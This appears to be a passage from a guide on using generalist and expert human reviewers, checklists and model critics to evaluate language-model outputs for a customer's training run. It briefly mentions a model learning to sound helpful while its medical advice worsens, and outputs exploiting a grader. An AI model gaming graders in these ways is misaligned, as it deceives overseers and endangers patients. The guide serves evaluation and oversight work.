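Experts are not always better at the checks in the left-hand column. A doctor might have let through the padded answers in OpenAI's medical tutorial, for example. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answered questions about research papers. Only one deliberately checked its citations, and the others noticed wrong ones only by accident. Citation checks are therefore a good job for a generalist.

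Generalists can also judge correctness by comparing outputs with an authoritative answer. Two researchers did this for *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, and the paper notes that the task didn't require specialist legal knowledge. Experts can write reference answers before training, but a reader who relies on them may reject a valid answer that differs from the reference.

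Without a reference, non-experts are much less reliable. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 patients' questions, without telling them which chatbot wrote each answer. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The comparison is inexact because the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness. But a model that learns to sound helpful could keep the laypeople's approval while its medical advice gets worse.

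Lay participants in *But it sounded confident* often identified a chatbot's inaccurate medical advice, but they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Flags from generalist readers are therefore useful evidence of errors, and much more informative than the absence of a flag.

### Dividing 300 outputs

Suppose a customer has 300 outputs from a checkpoint it may deploy, and each one takes an expert ten minutes to judge. Generalists can do a first reading, or triage, in two minutes each, and in this example they flag 60 outputs:

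| Plan | Generalist hours | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read all 300 | 0 | 50 |
| Generalists read all 300, then experts read the 60 flagged and 30 random unflagged | 10 | 15 |

The second plan saves 35 expert hours. Having experts read the 30 unflagged outputs takes five hours, but it is the only way to find out what the generalists miss. Without it, the customer would learn how many of the flags were false alarms, but would not learn about an unsafe dose that looked ordinary to a non-expert.

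Suppose the experts confirm faults in 24 of the 60 flagged outputs and find none in the 30 unflagged outputs they read. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the unflagged outputs could still be faulty, or about 22 of the 240. The full set of 300 could then contain 24 to 46 faulty outputs, or 8% to 15%. At the upper end, the generalists would have caught only about half of them.

If the experts find one fault among the 30, the best estimate is eight faults among the 240 and 32 in total, of which the generalists caught three-quarters. One example is too few for a precise figure, so asking the expert what sign revealed the fault is more useful. If a generalist can learn to spot the same sign, rereading the 240 unflagged outputs would take eight hours of generalist time and very little expert time.

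These calculations assume the experts are always right. Experts often disagree, so a second expert should independently read about 20 of the 90 outputs, which takes a little over three hours.

The experts shouldn't know which outputs the generalists flagged, because seeing someone else's opinion first can pull their judgements towards it. It is best to shuffle all 90 outputs together and remove any notes. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but hiding the flags is easy.

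The plan can change as results come in. If the first 20 flagged outputs mostly show the same exploit, the customer knows enough to repair the grader and can spend the remaining hours on unflagged outputs. Reading more of those would tighten the limit on missed faults.

The full plan is too slow for a job that is still running, since OpenAI's 20-step example would finish in about four hours. It suits a paused job or a finished checkpoint. During the run, generalists can watch for visible signs and send an expert the few outputs that puzzle them.

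### Checklists written by experts

An expert can make the generalists' reading more useful by turning professional knowledge into a checklist of questions that they can answer from the text. For medical advice, these could include whether the answer states a maximum dose and whether it says when the patient should seek emergency help.

Even doctors can easily miss omissions like these. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares the verdicts of two groups of physicians on Chinese medical answers. The hardest cases often involved broadly plausible answers that omitted emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans. A checklist prompts the reader to look for missing information.

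Breaking an answer into separate points also helps experts agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers either rated legal answers as a whole on a five-point scale or judged them point by point. Their agreement on correctness was 11% higher when they judged point by point.

The first version of a checklist will probably contain vague questions, and disagreements between readers show where they are. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes revising items in a checklist for assessing published studies when a language model and human experts had read them differently. Agreement improved, even after correction for chance. *Thomson* (2026), which calls domain experts an "expensive, low-throughput resource", recommends screening draft guidelines for gaps before any expert uses them. A generalist could do this by trying the checklist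 on ten outputs and noting every question that was hard to answer.

Better agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, as *Agreement Without Alignment* showed for language-model judges. It's still worth borrowing the paper's practice of using ordinary code to check for repetition, cut-off endings and stray formatting if the code agrees with most judges at least 90% of the time. That leaves people more time for questions that can't be checked with software.

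A checklist doesn't make a language model an expert either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal exam. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave higher scores than the examining committee and missed many of the weaknesses the committee found.

A checklist also covers only the faults its author thought of, so the last item should be an open question about anything else that looks strange, and an expert should read some outputs without the checklist.

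### Critiques written by models

A language model can also point out possible faults for a reader to check. In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, using programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. It caught substantially more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

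CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than the reviewers did. Reviewers who edited its critiques produced more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer false or trivial complaints than the model alone.

The researchers then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The critiques revealed some overlooked faults, but the comparison favours them because people rechecked only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

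Later studies suggest that evidence helps non-experts more than a verdict does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, the results were:

| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
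|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Workers who saw only quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. In a later round, after the workers had gained experience, quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

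*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a similar weakness on harder questions. When non-experts saw a model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. People gained mainly by adopting its correct suggestions and didn't become significantly better at catching its mistakes. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped on some factual and reading tasks but not at all on detecting deception, which is probably the closest of these tasks to spotting an exploit.

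False alarms can also use up the expert time that a model reader was supposed to save. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests in which language models reviewed work, half of it correct and half flawed. They missed 1.4% of the flawed work and wrongly rejected 39% of the correct work. When they also saw a detailed record of how someone had done the work, they missed none of the flawed work but rejected 60% of the correct work. The record was worth using only if a missed error did at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

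At those rates, a model that read 300 outputs, 30 of them faulty, would wrongly flag about 105 good ones without the record and 162 with it. Checking those false alarms would take experts 17.5 and 27 hours respectively. In the earlier example, the generalists raised 36 false alarms, which took the experts six hours to check. A critic, like any other model reader, therefore needs to be tested on judged outputs before its flags determine what the experts read.

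A generalist can get some of the benefit with less risk by recording a verdict before opening the critique. The critique should quote the passage it objects to and the source that contradicts it, without giving an overall verdict. The generalist then looks up both quotations and discards any objection that doesn't match them. This catches errors like those *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes, in which AI reviewers confidently criticised figures in research papers that they had never seen. An objection that passes the check but depends on medical or legal judgement should go to an expert.

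### When to hold back for lack of experts

A customer shouldn't start training if qualified experts still disagree after the customer has added missing context and split the task into clearer parts. Training would then fit the model to one expert's opinion, and nobody could tell whether later outputs were getting worse. Training is also unwise if no expert can spend even five hours judging about 30 outputs beforehand, at ten minutes each, because the customer would have no independent check on the grader.

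Whether to deploy depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. If the model drafts internal summaries that colleagues will correct, 30 clean unflagged outputs may be enough. If it recommends doses, and a dangerous dose in 1% of answers would be unacceptable, 30 is far too few. An expert would have to read 299 randomly chosen outputs and find them all clean to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. That would take nearly all of the 50 hours that the triage saved, and more outputs would be needed if experts tend to miss some faults.

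Having a reviewer approve every output before use works only if the reviewer can recognise the faults. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to detect and address anomalies once the rules for those systems apply. A generalist who can't recognise an unsafe dose would struggle to meet that standard.

Even expert approval has limits. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who assessed skin conditions with help from a model, not knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Approving every output also takes a lot of time, and a customer who can't find 50 expert hours for one test is unlikely to find them every week.

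It may be better to choose a narrower task. For example, a customer could train a model to find and quote the relevant passages of a judgment rather than to advise on the judgment's legal effect. A generalist can check that the quotations are accurate, and a lawyer can spend their limited time deciding whether the passages are the right ones and what they mean for the client.
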